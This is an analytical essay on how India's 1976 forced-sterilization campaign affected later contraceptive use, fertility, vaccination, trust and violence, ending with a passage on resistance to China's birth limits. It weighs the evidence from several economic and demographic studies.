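The figure for female sterilization is a share of all married women, though press reports sometimes describe it as a share of all contraceptive use. Among couples using any method in 2023–24, 53 per cent relied on the woman's sterilization and fewer than 1 per cent on the man's.

The 1992–93 figure of 3.5 per cent for male sterilization must still have included husbands sterilized in 1976. These men dropped out of the survey as their wives passed the age of 49, and few younger men had vasectomies. The fall to 0.3 per cent therefore came partly from ageing, and does not mean that men were turning away from vasectomy faster than before.

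The table shows little sign that the Emergency did lasting harm to contraceptive use in general. Overall use rose from 41 to 69 per cent in three decades, and condom use quadrupled between 1992–93 and 2019–21. Female sterilization held steady after the national targets ended. It is now most common in Andhra Pradesh, according to Oneindia's *Why Are Indian Women Still Bearing The Contraception Burden?*, even though sterilizations there more than quadrupled in 1976–77. Contraceptive use might have risen earlier or further without the Emergency, but the surveys cannot test that.

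One worrying change in the latest survey is that use of modern methods fell by 3.7 percentage points in about four years, while use of traditional methods, chiefly withdrawal and avoiding sex on fertile days, rose from 10.3 to 16.4 per cent. Sterilization accounts for only 1.2 points of the fall, so the rest must have come from methods such as condoms, pills and IUDs.

The published fact sheets omit those methods, so nobody outside the survey can tell which of them lost users. Health ministry sources told The Indian Express that they had cut some indicators because other surveys already reported them (*Key health and population indicators, anaemia data*, 2026). The newspaper points out that no other government survey covers the type of contraceptive people use. The results are provisional, and a full national report is due.

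A change this sudden, almost fifty years after the Emergency, probably has a more recent cause. Side effects may be part of it. A woman at a Delhi clinic told New Lines she had her IUD removed because of weakness and heavy bleeding, and ASHAs said one such experience could put off a whole neighbourhood. Women made the same complaint about the loop in 1966, so this kind of distrust predates the Emergency.

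### Why men stayed out

New Lines argues that the backlash against the Emergency made later governments afraid to aim family planning at men, so the burden fell on women. There is a good deal of truth in this, and the journalist Mara Hvistendahl adds that officials may have preferred to target women because they seemed less likely to protest. But fear of men's anger seems to have been only part of the reason. The number of vasectomies recovered until 1986–87, when most adult men could still remember 1976 well, and collapsed only afterwards. If memory had been the main obstacle, the recovery should have been hardest in the first ten years and easier later.

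Health workers' habits fit the timing better, since by the late 1980s staff could fill their quotas with women alone. Thirty years later, ASHAs still mainly visit women. New Lines interviewed five at the Delhi clinic, some with more than 15 years in the job, and none had ever persuaded a man to have a vasectomy. Some said men refused even to discuss it and sent them to their wives. About one man in three thinks contraception is women's business, according to ETV Bharat's *न के बराबर पुरुष कराते नसबंदी, क्या है वजह?* (2026).

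Men also fear that vasectomy will make them weak or impotent. Doctors interviewed for Deccan Herald's *Family planning onus still rests entirely on women* (2026) said that it does neither, and that most men can do light work within 48 hours, while a woman may need two weeks to recover from sterilization. They said wives often stop their husbands from having a vasectomy because they worry about his ability to work. Renu Devi, a housewife in Delhi, told New Lines that she chose to be sterilized herself for this reason. For a family that depends on the husband's wages, even a small risk to his wages may seem worse than a larger risk to the wife's health. This mistaken belief about vasectomy can lead couples to choose female sterilization even if they don't remember the Emergency.

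The Emergency probably reinforced these fears. Millennium Post's *India confronts its mass sterilisation past and potential of demographic future* (2025), a news agency report for the Emergency's fiftieth anniversary, says that many communities equated male sterilization with emasculation. Millions of men had been sterilized under threat or force, so it was easy to see a vasectomy as a humiliation. But even before 1976, Indian men were hard to persuade, and most of those who came forward wanted the payment. Worldwide, too, more women than men are sterilized. Without the Emergency, India would probably still have relied mainly on sterilizing women, though perhaps less completely.

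### Did silence slow the fall in fertility?

The demographer Tim Dyson argues in *From Anxiety to Unconcern on Population* that the Emergency did harm because, after the political backlash, leaders generally avoided talking about family planning and population growth. Partly as a result, he says, fertility fell slowly between 1971 and 2016, and the population grew from 548 million to more than 1.3 billion.

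The table shows fertility, meaning the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at that year's birth rates. The 2016 figure is Dyson's, and the others are from Business Standard's *Explained* (2026).

| Period | Births per woman | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1981 | 5.2 to 4.5 | 1.4% |
| 1981–1991 | 4.5 to 3.6 | 2.2% |
| 1991–2016 | 3.6 to 2.4 | 1.6% |
| 2016–2024 | 2.4 to 1.9 | 2.9% |

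Fertility fell faster in the decade after 1981 than in the one before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the backlash slowed the decline. Dyson could reply that Mrs Gandhi's new government had revived the programme by then, with more money and higher targets, and that this shows how much political support matters. But in that case the programme was seriously neglected only from 1977 to about 1980.

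The slower fall after 1991 fits his argument better, since national targets ended during that period. Even so, the slowdown had a modest effect. If fertility had kept falling by 2.2 per cent a year, it would have reached replacement level, about 2.1 births per woman, in about 2015 instead of about 2020. Fertility fell fastest after 2016, without a national campaign for smaller families.

Fertility also differs between states by much more than national leaders' silence on family planning could explain. In 2024 it was 1.3 children per woman in Kerala and Tamil Nadu but 2.9 in Bihar and 2.6 in Uttar Pradesh, although all four had the same national leaders. Girls' schooling and access to contraceptives probably explain more of the difference. Kerala's literacy rate was already far above Bihar's in 1971.

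Andhra Pradesh gives Dyson's argument some support. Its fertility fell from 3.0 in 1993 to about 1.5 thirty years later, and N. Chandrababu Naidu, its chief minister for much of the 1990s and early 2000s, openly promoted family planning. This evidence is not conclusive, because Kerala and Tamil Nadu ended up with even lower fertility. But Naidu's career shows that an elected leader could campaign for smaller families after the Emergency and survive politically, so politicians who stayed silent did so by choice and were perhaps overcautious.

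Some of the population growth that Dyson describes would have happened anyway. Death rates fell sharply over the same years, and a young population keeps growing for decades after couples start having fewer children.

### How politicians use the memory

Memories of the forced sterilizations of 1976 still seem to protect men from coercion more than they protect women. In February 2020 the Congress government of Madhya Pradesh ordered male health workers to recruit at least one man each for a vasectomy or risk losing their pay or their jobs. The opposition Bharatiya Janata Party compared the order to the Emergency, and the government withdrew it within days. Yet when Human Rights Watch investigated in 2012, officials in much of the country were making similar threats over women's sterilizations.

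Forced sterilization did not discredit every kind of pressure to have fewer children. Several states, including Andhra Pradesh, have barred people with more than two children from standing in local elections. In 2026 Naidu described the Andhra Pradesh law to the state assembly as part of his earlier work on family planning. Other states have proposed limiting government benefits to families with at most two children. These rules have caused less anger than forced sterilization, probably in part because they affect fewer people and nobody has to undergo surgery.

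The fiftieth anniversary of the Emergency, in June 2025, brought survivors' accounts back into the news. Amina Hasan, 83, of Aligarh in Uttar Pradesh, recalled men hiding in fields and wells when officials came. Poonam Muttreja, head of the Population Foundation of India, a research and campaign group, said that the coercion had "set back reproductive rights for both men and women". She also criticized both two-child rules and politicians who wanted women to have more babies, arguing that both use women's bodies to meet demographic goals.

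Southern politicians have been the most prominent advocates of larger families. In March 2026 Naidu, again chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, proposed paying 25,000 rupees to couples who have a second or third child, according to The Indian Express' *Andhra Pradesh to give Rs 25,000 for second, third child*. By May he was offering 30,000 for a third child and 40,000 for a fourth. His draft policy also included monthly nutrition payments for third children, free schooling and longer parental leave. In August Tamil Nadu announced that it would extend maternity leave for a government employee's third child from 12 weeks to a year, whereas in 1976 some states had rewarded their employees for limiting the size of their families.

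One reason is the cost of an ageing population, and another is power in parliament. Later governments extended the Emergency's freeze on each state's share of seats, which still follows the 1971 census. If India redistributes seats by current population, the south will lose some of its share to the north, where fertility stayed high longer. Naidu announced his larger payments weeks after the defeat of a bill on redrawing constituencies, according to Hindustan Times' *What's behind Andhra's ‘have 3-4 kids’ cash incentive?* (2026).

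At a meeting of southern chief ministers in August 2026, C. Joseph Vijay of Tamil Nadu asked the central government to guarantee by law that no state's share would fall. He argued that public policy should not penalize states "for fulfilling national objectives". Southern leaders present family planning as a national duty that their states carried out well, although two million of the sterilizations of 1976–77 took place in the south.

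## Lasting distrust of vaccines, clinics and politicians in India

Indians went on using contraception after the Emergency, but they may have lost trust in unrelated health services that the same people provided. According to *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* (Sur, 2021), the health ministry that had run the sterilization campaign introduced the country's first immunization programme in 1978. The nurse-midwives and community health workers who had pressed people into sterilization now had to persuade parents to vaccinate their children.

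Economists have looked for wider damage from the sterilization campaign in vaccination records, clinic visits, opinion surveys and crime figures. The best evidence is that children born in the six years after the campaign began were less likely to be vaccinated in the states where officials had exceeded their sterilization targets by the most. Several studies also report effects thirty or forty years later, but most compare states that already differed in many ways before 1975.

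### Brothers and sisters

In *When sterilizations lower immunizations*, the economists Charlotte Pelras and Andréa Renk used a 1982 survey of rural households that recorded whether each child had received any vaccine and, separately, the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Pelras and Renk argue that vaccination depends heavily on trust, because parents cannot tell a vaccine from any other injection and see nothing happen when it works.

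Their 2022 working paper measures coercion by how far each state exceeded the target that the central government had set for it:

overshoot = (operations in 1976–77 − central target) ÷ central target

A state that just met its target scores 0. A state that carried out twice its target scores 1, and half its operations count as excessive. Pelras and Renk treat the target as the number a state could reach without unusual force, because the ministry calculated it from population, literacy, past results and other factors. This assumption is generous to the ministry, which had raised the national target by 71 per cent in a year, and a state that scored 0 may still have used force.

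The table shows this measure alongside excess sterilization, which compares a state with its own previous year. The overshoot column is calculated from the Shah Commission's figures.

| | Overshoot | Excess sterilization |
|---|---|---|
| Haryana | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| West Bengal | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Maharashtra | 0.5 | 0.4 |
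| Tamil Nadu | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Kerala | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Uttar Pradesh, where police shot protesters at Muzaffarnagar, had only an average overshoot of its sterilization target. Haryana ranks first partly because the ministry gave it a low target. With its earlier target of 74,300, its overshoot would be 2.0, below Madhya Pradesh's.

Pelras and Renk then compared children born after April 1976, who were up to 6 years old at the time of the survey, with children aged 7 to 14. In simplified form, their model is

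vaccinated = β × (overshoot × born after) + mother + birth year + controls + error,

where "vaccinated" is 1 if the child received the vaccine and 0 if not. The mother term removes everything about a family that stayed the same, such as the mother's schooling or the distance to a clinic. The result therefore depends only on mothers who had children both before and after April 1976, of whom there were 1,527, with 5,359 children. The birth-year term removes changes that affected all Indian children of the same age, including the fact that a baby has had less time than a ten-year-old to get a vaccine.

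Suppose that younger siblings were 5 percentage points less likely than older ones to have had any vaccine in a state that just met its target, and 19 points less likely in a state that reached twice its target. Then β would be −14 points. A second version of the model includes many more children but controls for less, because it compares children in the same village instead of the same family.

| | Average for all children | Change per unit of overshoot, siblings | p-value | Change per unit of overshoot, same village | p-value |
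|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any vaccine | 75% | −13.8 points | 0.014 | −13.6 points | 0.010 |
| Triple vaccine | about 20% | −7.3 points | 0.225 | −7.0 points | 0.061 |
| Birth in hospital | 8% | −10.4 points | 0.163 | −6.0 points | 0.057 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if coercion had no effect. Pelras and Renk estimate losses, relative to the averages, of 17 per cent for any vaccine and 34 per cent for the triple vaccine when half of a state's operations were excessive. The second figure is larger only because few children got the triple vaccine.

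### Problems with the vaccination figures

The survey covers more than 9,000 children, but coercion varies only between 16 states, so ordinary methods make the results look too certain. Pelras and Renk corrected for the small number of states by simulating how often chance alone would produce a result this large. The sibling result for the triple vaccine, −7.3 points with a standard error of 3.4, looks significant before the correction, but the corrected p-value is 0.225, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

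The result for any vaccine meets that standard but is flawed in another way, because the older children could have had the smallpox vaccine and the youngest could not. India stopped vaccinating children against smallpox after eradicating the disease in the late 1970s. Among the older children, 84 per cent had received some vaccine but only 18 per cent had received the triple vaccine, so for most of them "any vaccine" probably meant the smallpox or tuberculosis vaccine.

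The birth-year term removes the national effect of ending smallpox vaccination, but that effect must have been greatest in states where children had received few other vaccines. If those states also had the most coercion, part of the 14-point loss is unrelated to sterilization. This is quite possible, because mothers in high-overshoot states had less schooling and married younger. Pelras and Renk acknowledge that the measure is imprecise. The triple vaccine avoids this problem because doctors gave it to children under five both before and after the Emergency, but the results for it are statistically weaker.

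The loss cannot have grown in proportion to overshoot across the whole range. At 7.3 points per unit, triple-vaccine coverage in Haryana would have fallen by 24 points, more than the share of children in the whole sample who had the vaccine. Pelras and Renk also split the states into high-coercion and low-coercion halves, which avoids this problem, and still found fewer vaccinations in the high-coercion half. The working paper's claim that 6 million fewer children received the triple vaccine does not follow from its own numbers, since seven points of the 37 million young children it mentions is about 2.6 million.

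Other measures of coercion give mixed support. With excess sterilization instead of overshoot, the fall in uptake of any vaccine remains clear, as does the fall in uptake of the triple vaccine when the comparison is within villages. With the number of vasectomies per person, none of the results meets the usual standard of statistical significance. The link between sterilization and the Congress vote in 1977 had the same weakness.

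Pelras and Renk also tried to measure coercion by district. They had figures for about half the districts in their sample, mostly from states with less coercion, and had to guess each district's target from its population.

| Change per unit of overshoot, in points | Any vaccine | Triple vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| All districts, state measure, siblings | −13.8 | −7.3 |
| Districts with figures, state measure, siblings | −5.8 | −5.9 |
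| Districts with figures, district measure, siblings | −2.6 | −3.8 |
| Districts with figures, district measure, same village | −4.7 | −5.8 |

The estimated losses are smaller, especially for receiving any vaccine at all, but every estimate shows a decline, and the two village results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The version of *When sterilizations lower immunizations* published in the journal World Development in 2023 uses the rise in each district's sterilizations from the previous period and still finds a substantial fall in vaccination. Districts provide many more comparisons than 16 states, and their results depend less on what made Haryana or Madhya Pradesh unusual.

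Trends before the Emergency also support the theory, though not conclusively. When Pelras and Renk grouped the children by two-year periods of birth, the estimates were lower after the Emergency than before it, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant. The decline began slightly before 1976, as one would expect, because a child born in 1975 might still have been waiting for a vaccine when the campaign began. Hospital births rose briefly just after the Emergency, which does not fit the theory, but Pelras and Renk consider that result less reliable.

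Vaccination probably fell, but by how much is much less certain. The estimates from the district figures are safer to rely on than the 17 and 34 per cent in the working paper.

### Distrust or fewer vaccinators

Children could also have missed vaccines because nobody offered them. Pelras and Renk tested this by comparing the number of health centres and medical staff in high- and low-coercion states, and found no larger decline in the high-coercion states. Low-coercion states did add primary health centres sooner after the Emergency, but high-coercion states had added more of the smaller subcentres just before it.

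These counts show whether a nurse had a post, but not whether she visited the villages. Pelras and Renk concede that vaccinators may have been afraid to go where officials had used force. In that case the campaign would still have reduced vaccination, but through staff's fear rather than parents' distrust.

The differences between families suggest that parents' attitudes mattered. Triple vaccination fell by 19 points per unit of overshoot among children of literate mothers, compared with 3 points among children of mothers who could not read. Pelras and Renk take schooling as a sign that a family followed the news and so knew more about the campaign. If the problem had been nurses staying away, vaccination would probably have fallen more in families with less schooling, because they were less likely to seek out a clinic. But children of literate mothers were also more likely to get the triple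 vaccine to begin with, so their rate had further to fall.

Comparing villages by distance from a hospital gives a similar result. The share of children with any vaccine fell by 28 points per unit in villages within five kilometres of a rural hospital, against 12 points in villages further away. People near a hospital may have seen more of the operations and their complications. A shortage of vaccinators, by contrast, should have hurt remote villages most. But the sample includes only 1,340 children from the closer villages, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

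Pelras and Renk found no change in how long mothers breastfed, and birth rates in high-coercion states followed the same trend as elsewhere. This is evidence against two other possible explanations, that parents cared less about children born after the campaign or had more of them to care for.

The groups that suffered most do not seem to have reacted most, which is harder to explain. For any vaccine, the loss was 6.5 points per unit among families from religious minorities and the lowest castes and tribes, and 15.5 points among other families. For the triple vaccine, the two losses were about the same. Pelras and Renk suggest that minorities may have lost trust across the country, including in states with little coercion, which a comparison between states would miss. The averages are consistent with this, since triple vaccination rose after the Emergency among other families but fell slightly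 among minorities. The explanation is plausible, but the same figures would appear if minorities had gained less from new health services.

Most parents of the younger children had not been sterilized themselves, since they went on to have a baby, so their reaction must have come largely from what they saw or heard. Research that Pelras and Renk cite describes a similar reaction in Pakistan, where vaccination fell after the Taliban publicized a vaccination campaign that the CIA had used to look for Osama bin Laden. The connection was closer in Pakistan, because the deception involved vaccines.

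### The polio rumour of 2002

In 2002, polio spread across northern India, and some parents refused the oral vaccine because they believed it would make their children sterile. Pelras and Renk quote a January 2003 New York Times report by Amy Waldman, which describes a mother who had heard this in her Muslim neighbourhood. Officials and community leaders told Waldman that parents refused largely because of a rumour that the drops were part of a government scheme to control the population.

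Waldman reported of the rumour that "no one knows how it started". It may have grown out of the Emergency, since officials had singled out Muslims in 1976 and anyone over about 35 in 2002 could remember that, but the evidence for a link is the resemblance between the two stories.

Before 1976, Indians had already suspected health workers of secretly preventing births, as in the 1960 rumour about injections in Mahomedpur. The Emergency probably made such stories easier to believe, since the government really had sterilized people by force.

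Sur notes that rumours that vaccines cause sterility or impotence returned during a national vaccination drive in 2017 and again during the COVID-19 pandemic, when India's health minister denied them on Twitter. The study of siblings cannot show whether the polio rumour did more damage in places that the 1976 campaign had hit hard, because its survey took place twenty years before the rumour.

### Vaccines and clinics in 2015–16

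Sur goes much further than Pelras and Renk, and argues that the sterilization campaign helps to explain why India's vaccination rate is low today. Sur uses the National Family Health Survey of 2015–16 to compare the share of 13 vaccine doses that children under five had received with excess sterilization in their state in 1976–77, and finds that vaccination is lower in states where the campaign grew more.

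That comparison could mislead because officials may have used more force in states that already had poor health services or less schooling, where vaccination would have been low anyway. Sur therefore uses the distance from Delhi to the state capital as an instrumental variable, meaning something that influenced how intense the campaign was in a state but had no other effect on vaccination. Sanjay Gandhi's influence was strongest near Delhi, and D. R. Gwatkin had earlier found that distance could explain two thirds of the variation between states.

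The calculation has two steps. It first predicts each state's excess sterilization from its distance to Delhi:

S = a + b × distance + error

It then relates vaccination to the predicted value, Ŝ, instead of the actual one:

vaccination = c + d × Ŝ + error

If distance affected vaccination only through the campaign, d would measure the campaign's effect. Sur estimates that an average rise in excess sterilization, from zero to about 3.5, lowers the share of fully vaccinated children by 8.1 percentage points. That share averages 32.1 per cent across the whole sample.

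Sur checked the instrument, distance from Delhi, and found that it did not predict the growth of sterilization in 1975–76, before Sanjay Gandhi's campaign, or the growth in women's sterilizations in 1976–77. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur 2021) adds that distance was unrelated to population growth, the Muslim share of the population, income per person or earlier support for Congress.

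These checks make it more likely that distance captures Sanjay's influence, but distance could still be linked to vaccination in other ways. States far from Delhi include Kerala and Tamil Nadu, where girls' schooling and health services developed early. Mothers with more schooling are more likely to vaccinate their children, whatever happened in 1976.

Sur's estimate for child deaths suggests that the method picks up older differences between states, such as poverty and sanitation. The average rise in excess sterilization adds 2.7 points to the probability that a child under five has died, which averages 4.5 per cent across the whole sample. If the estimate were right, the figure without the campaign would be only 1.8 per cent, and forced sterilizations in 1976 would account for about 60 per cent of child deaths four decades later. An 8-point drop in complete vaccination could not cause that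 many deaths, so much of the effect must come from the older differences.

The reasons mothers gave for giving birth at home are also ambiguous. Sur finds the largest vaccination gaps in doses that hospitals give at birth, and more home births in the states with more sterilization. Mothers there were more likely to say that a hospital birth was not customary or not necessary, that their husband or family did not allow it, or that they did not trust the facility. Only the last reason is about distrust of clinics, and the others could reflect customs and limits on women's freedom that long predate the Emergency.

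Public clinics in India are almost free, and their staff are better qualified than private providers, most of whom have no formal medical qualification. Yet public clinics have only about a fifth of the primary care market. Sur suggests this is because the sterilization campaign taught people to distrust public doctors. They had good reason to. The survey by Pai Panandiker and colleagues found that recruiters quietly told doubtful people that the operation could be reversed, and that nobody explained how it worked.

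With the same instrument, Sur estimates that an average rise in excess sterilization lowers the use of public health care by 18.6 percentage points, from an average of 44.2 per cent. Households in the harder-hit states were more likely to complain of poor care, but no more likely to complain that public clinics were far away, badly staffed or slow. In a separate survey from 2011–12, households in these states had less confidence in government doctors and more in private ones.

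Low opinions of public clinics in the harder-hit states may reflect distrust left over from 1976, but the clinics there may also really have been worse. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from an opinion survey unless it also measures how well doctors treated their patients.

Because there are few states to compare, Sur used Congress's 1977 vote in each constituency as a finer measure of sterilization. The vote is a poor measure because it also reflected arrests, demolitions and party alliances. Andhra Pradesh had a large campaign but voted heavily for Congress, so its campaign would appear mild on this measure.

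### Confidence in politicians

Sur also reports in the 2023 paper on Congress's decline that households in states with more forced sterilization have less confidence in politicians today. Sur suggests that the campaign discredited the whole political class because Congress was by far the largest party.

The result shows only that confidence in politicians is lower in those states now. Voters in Uttar Pradesh or Madhya Pradesh have had decades of other experiences with politicians, and may already have trusted them less in 1970. This is the weakest of Sur's claims, because there is no comparison with the period before the Emergency, either between siblings or from earlier surveys.

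Election results give some evidence of how long political anger lasted, but researchers disagree about it. Sur found that Congress did worse in the high-sterilization states in almost every election up to 2019. Pelras and Renk, who measured coercion by overshoot and used state totals, found a clear effect in 1977 that did not recur, except perhaps in 1989, by which time a corruption scandal had implicated the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi. If the length of the effect depends on the choice of measure, the data cannot support a claim that it was permanent.

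### Violence in the hardest-hit districts

*Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026), the June 2026 version of the study also known as *Male sterilization and violence*, tracks crime in 199 districts from 1972 to 2013. It classes districts as high-coercion if the share of sterilized couples had grown by more than 3.4 times its earlier level, and compares them with the other districts before and after 1976. The study found that annual murders rose by 8 per million people more in high-coercion districts than elsewhere, or 17 per cent of the average for the whole period. Reported rapes rose by 7 per million more, or 33 per cent.

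Singh and Vincent suggest that the campaign humiliated men by threatening their role as fathers and breadwinners, and that some responded with violence. An opposition slogan at the time appealed to the same fear, and people understood it as a call to vote Indira Gandhi out and save their manhood.

Their data have advantages over Sur's because they cover districts instead of states, include crime figures from before the campaign, and follow the same places for decades. The result does not depend on any single district, but the estimates for other crimes depend heavily on the definition of a high-coercion district.

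| Change per million people a year | Growth in share of couples sterilized | Share sterilized in 1976–77 | Rise in share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murders | +8.1 | +5.3 | +7.8 |
| Reported rapes | +6.9 | +7.8 | +9.8 |
| Property crimes | −141.5 | +200.7 | +162.4 |
| Riots | −29.4 | +26.8 | +23.3 |

Murder and rape rise under every definition. Property crime and riots fall under the first and rise under the other two, and all of these changes are statistically significant. Singh and Vincent reply that the first definition best captures the sudden use of force, while the others may reflect long-standing differences between districts. That may be right, but the method produces significant changes in opposite directions for riots, which is a reason to be cautious about its other results.

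The evidence is stronger for murder than for rape. Police rarely miss a murder, but many women do not report rape. The increase in reported rapes was concentrated in states with more police per person, which suggests that some of it came from better recording. The increase is also smaller and less certain when larger districts get more weight. The murder result holds in both tests, and also when districts with different literacy, caste and occupations can follow different trends.

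District crime records begin in 1972, so Singh and Vincent can check only four years of earlier data for parallel trends, but they attribute differences in crime over the next 38 years to the campaign. The high-coercion districts had lower literacy, and any later change that affected less educated districts differently could widen the gap. The effect on murder remains significant until 2006. For rape, Singh and Vincent give both 2009 and 2013 as the last year of a significant effect.

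The men sterilized in 1976 cannot have committed most of the later crimes. They were about 35 on average, and so about 46 by 1988, while most people arrested for murder and rape between 1988 and 2020 were between 18 and 50. Singh and Vincent think that fathers passed their attitudes on to younger men. They find some support in a survey of 27,449 married women in 1998–99. Women in high-coercion districts were more accepting of wife-beating in some circumstances, had less say in decisions about their own health and faced more limits on their movement.

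Other findings fit less well. Women in high-coercion districts reported less violence by their husbands than women in other districts of the same state. In a survey of older people in 2017–18, men in high-coercion districts were less satisfied with their lives but no more likely to be depressed. Singh and Vincent call this evidence consistent with their explanation but don't claim that it proves a cause.

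Singh and Vincent also found no sign that the campaign reduced births overall. By 1986–87, couples in high-coercion districts who already had two or three children in 1976 had gone on to have 0.1 to 0.2 more children than similar couples elsewhere. Births in these districts began to rise around 1982, after Mrs Gandhi's return to power, and Singh and Vincent suggest this was because couples feared a new campaign. The effect is small and not consistent across their tests, but if it is real, the campaign led these couples to have more children, the opposite of its aim.

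### How long the distrust lasted

The study of siblings shows a drop in vaccination among children born up to 1982, about six years after the campaign began, but does not show whether the drop continued among children born later. Singh and Vincent find an effect on murder that lasts three decades, but murders are weak evidence of how much people trust doctors or officials.

Vaccination rose greatly despite any remaining distrust. About a fifth of the rural children in the 1982 survey had received the triple vaccine. In 2015–16, 78 per cent of Indian children aged 12 to 23 months had received all three doses of its successor. The two surveys cover different groups, but that does not explain such a large difference. Distrust may have slowed the increase in some places, and the polio refusals of 2002 show that it could still affect vaccination locally.

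Data from between 1982 and 2015 could settle much of the argument over whether the sterilization campaign caused the gap in vaccination. National health surveys took place in 1992–93, 1998–99 and 2005–06, and district sterilization figures now exist for the 1970s. If the campaign caused the gap, it should have opened between hard-hit and lightly hit districts in the same state after 1976, and probably narrowed as parents with no memory of the Emergency replaced those who had lived through it. A gap that already existed among children born in the 1960s would point to older causes.

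## Resistance to birth limits in China, 1979–2015

In 1983 Chinese doctors performed more than 20 million sterilizations, two and a half times as many as India recorded in 1976–77. Villagers resisted, and over the next five years the government allowed most rural couples a second child if their first was a girl. But it kept birth limits in force and did not drop the one-child rule until 2015, whereas India's campaign ended as soon as voters removed the government.

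### Permits, quotas and fines

The Chinese term *jihua shengyu*, birth planning, means planning by the state, not by couples. Mao Zedong originated the idea, and by the early 1970s the government was sending each locality a target for population growth along with its targets for steel and grain, according to White's *Birth Planning Between Plan And Market* (1991). The ideal then was two children. Official figures in White's *Implementing the “One-Child-per-Couple” Population Program in Rural China* (1987) show that the birth rate fell from 33 per 1,000 people in 1970 to 18 in 1979, so most of the decline came before the one-child policy.

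Leaders tightened the limit anyway because a large generation was about to reach childbearing age and they feared its children would cancel out economic growth. In September 1980 the Communist Party's Central Committee published an open letter calling on party members to take the lead in controlling population growth.

*Chinese State Birth Planning in the 1990s and Beyond* (Greenhalgh and Winckler 2001) describes the rules for married women. The report was written for the US immigration service and draws heavily on Chinese officials' internal publications. A woman needed a permit before becoming pregnant. She had to get an IUD within three to six months of giving birth, and after a second child she or her husband had to be sterilized. If she became pregnant without permission, officials expected her to have an abortion. Couples who signed a promise to stop at one child could get extra land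 or a health subsidy.

A couple who had an extra child paid a fine, and the child could lose access to school and health care. In rural Fujian in the late 1980s, the fine for a first unplanned birth was 50 to 90 per cent of an average person's yearly income. In the early 1990s it rose to two or three times what the couple had earned in the previous year.

Local officials, known as cadres, had to meet quotas for IUD insertions, abortions and sterilizations. A birth planning worker would first visit a woman alone, then return with village leaders and neighbours, who might remind her that the whole village could suffer if she refused. Officials called this "voluntarism", by which they meant persuading people to do what they would have to do anyway.

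The rules were strictest in the cities, where most people depended on the state for a job and often for housing. More than 90 per cent of births in large cities were only children, according to Whyte's *Modifying China's One-Child Policy*. Most of the resistance came from the countryside, where four fifths of the population lived in 1980.

### Why villagers wanted more children

White did fieldwork in Hubei province between 1982 and 1984, mainly at Hua Shan, a commune near Wuhan. A 1981 survey of 728 women of childbearing age in the province found that 5 per cent wanted one child, 51 per cent two, 28 per cent three and 15 per cent four. When asked why they wanted more, about half the people questioned mentioned support in old age, a quarter the family line and a fifth the need for labour. Their worry about old age was realistic, because retirement homes and pensions together reached fewer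 than 300,000 people in the Chinese countryside in 1980.

Economic reform made sons more valuable just as the state was limiting births. When one team of households at Hua Shan divided its collective fields in 1982, it gave men more land than women. White calculated that a family of four with two sons would earn about 14 per cent more from rice than one with two daughters.

The same reform weakened the people who had to enforce the limit. Villages had to pay for rewards and collect fines themselves, and commune officials admitted that they could not force villages to do so. Only three of the six Hua Shan villages for which White had information imposed any penalty in 1982. Four of the commune's five acknowledged third births in 1981 and 1982 were in villages with no penalty. In a village that threatened a fine of 200 yuan, a pregnant woman said she would have the child even if it cost 500.

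### Hiding, bribery and false reports

Women hid their pregnancies, gave birth at home, or stayed with relatives in a city where they could pay for medical care. Some bribed medical workers to remove an IUD or fake a sterilization, sometimes by leaving a shallow wound as proof. Parents sent a child born over the limit to live with relatives until the child was old enough that officials had to accept it. Some families kept moving and became known as birth planning "guerrillas". Others settled along provincial borders, where the authorities had little control.

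Fleeing the birth limits became easier as the government relaxed its restrictions on movement in the 1980s. By 1990 an estimated 20 million or more people were living away from their home villages. From 1987 local bureaus had orders to refuse work permits to anyone who had broken the birth rules, but fewer and fewer migrants applied for a permit.

Children whose parents defied the birth limits often had no household registration, which they needed for schooling and other services. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without registration, roughly 1 per cent of the population, and many of them were children born outside the plan.

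Village cadres often helped to conceal births. They were neighbours and relatives of the people they had to police, and would still be living among them after the campaign ended. Times Higher Education's *Girls and families pay for one-child policy*, a review of White's later book *China's Longest Campaign*, mentions women who escaped the limits by appealing to a cadre's sympathy or paying a large bribe. Cadres also had reason to fear angry villagers, who destroyed their property. The Chinese press reported cases of villagers blinding or murdering birth planning workers.

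A cadre who did not want to confront a family could leave the baby out of the birth report. In 1988 the government checked the figures with a national sample survey. In 16 of 29 provinces and regions, it found that the 1987 birth rate was at least 30 per cent higher than officials had reported.

Officials also had a financial reason to tolerate extra births. After budget reforms in 1984, family planning offices depended on fines from couples who had them. One county in Sichuan spent 606,000 yuan a year more than its budget between 1979 and 1987, and covered the difference with fines. White notes that officials in counties that prevented nearly all extra births soon saw the advantage of enforcing the limits less strictly. Village cadres, who did the dangerous work of collecting the fines, often had to hand most of the money to higher levels, so they had little reason to report these births.

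In *China's Longest Campaign* (2006), White sorts the resistance into evasion, collusion, cover-up, confrontation and accommodation, by which she means that parents kept within the limit by aborting female fetuses or by killing or abandoning baby girls. Jacka (2007), in *Population Governance in the PRC*, a review of three books, doubts the value of treating infanticide as resistance instead of desperation. Her objection is strong, since these parents harmed their daughters to obey the state's limit. In four communes in Anhui province, boys made up 57 to 62 per cent of recorded births in the early 1980s, when about 51 per cent would be normal. Some of the missing girls may have been alive but unreported.

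### The drive of 1983 and Document 7

In 1983 the government ordered the sterilization of couples under forty who had two or more children. It sent outside work teams into the villages because local cadres were reluctant to enforce the order. Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious liberty and human rights, reports 20.7 million sterilizations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million IUD insertions that year.

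The official sterilization figure for 1983 fits with other evidence. White reports that it was four times the 1982 number, which implies about 5 million in 1982, close to the annual average that Greenhalgh and Winckler give for 1971 to 1998. The official count may be too high, since cadres were reporting on their own performance. Taken at face value, it comes to about 20 operations per 1,000 people in China, compared with 13 in India in 1976–77.

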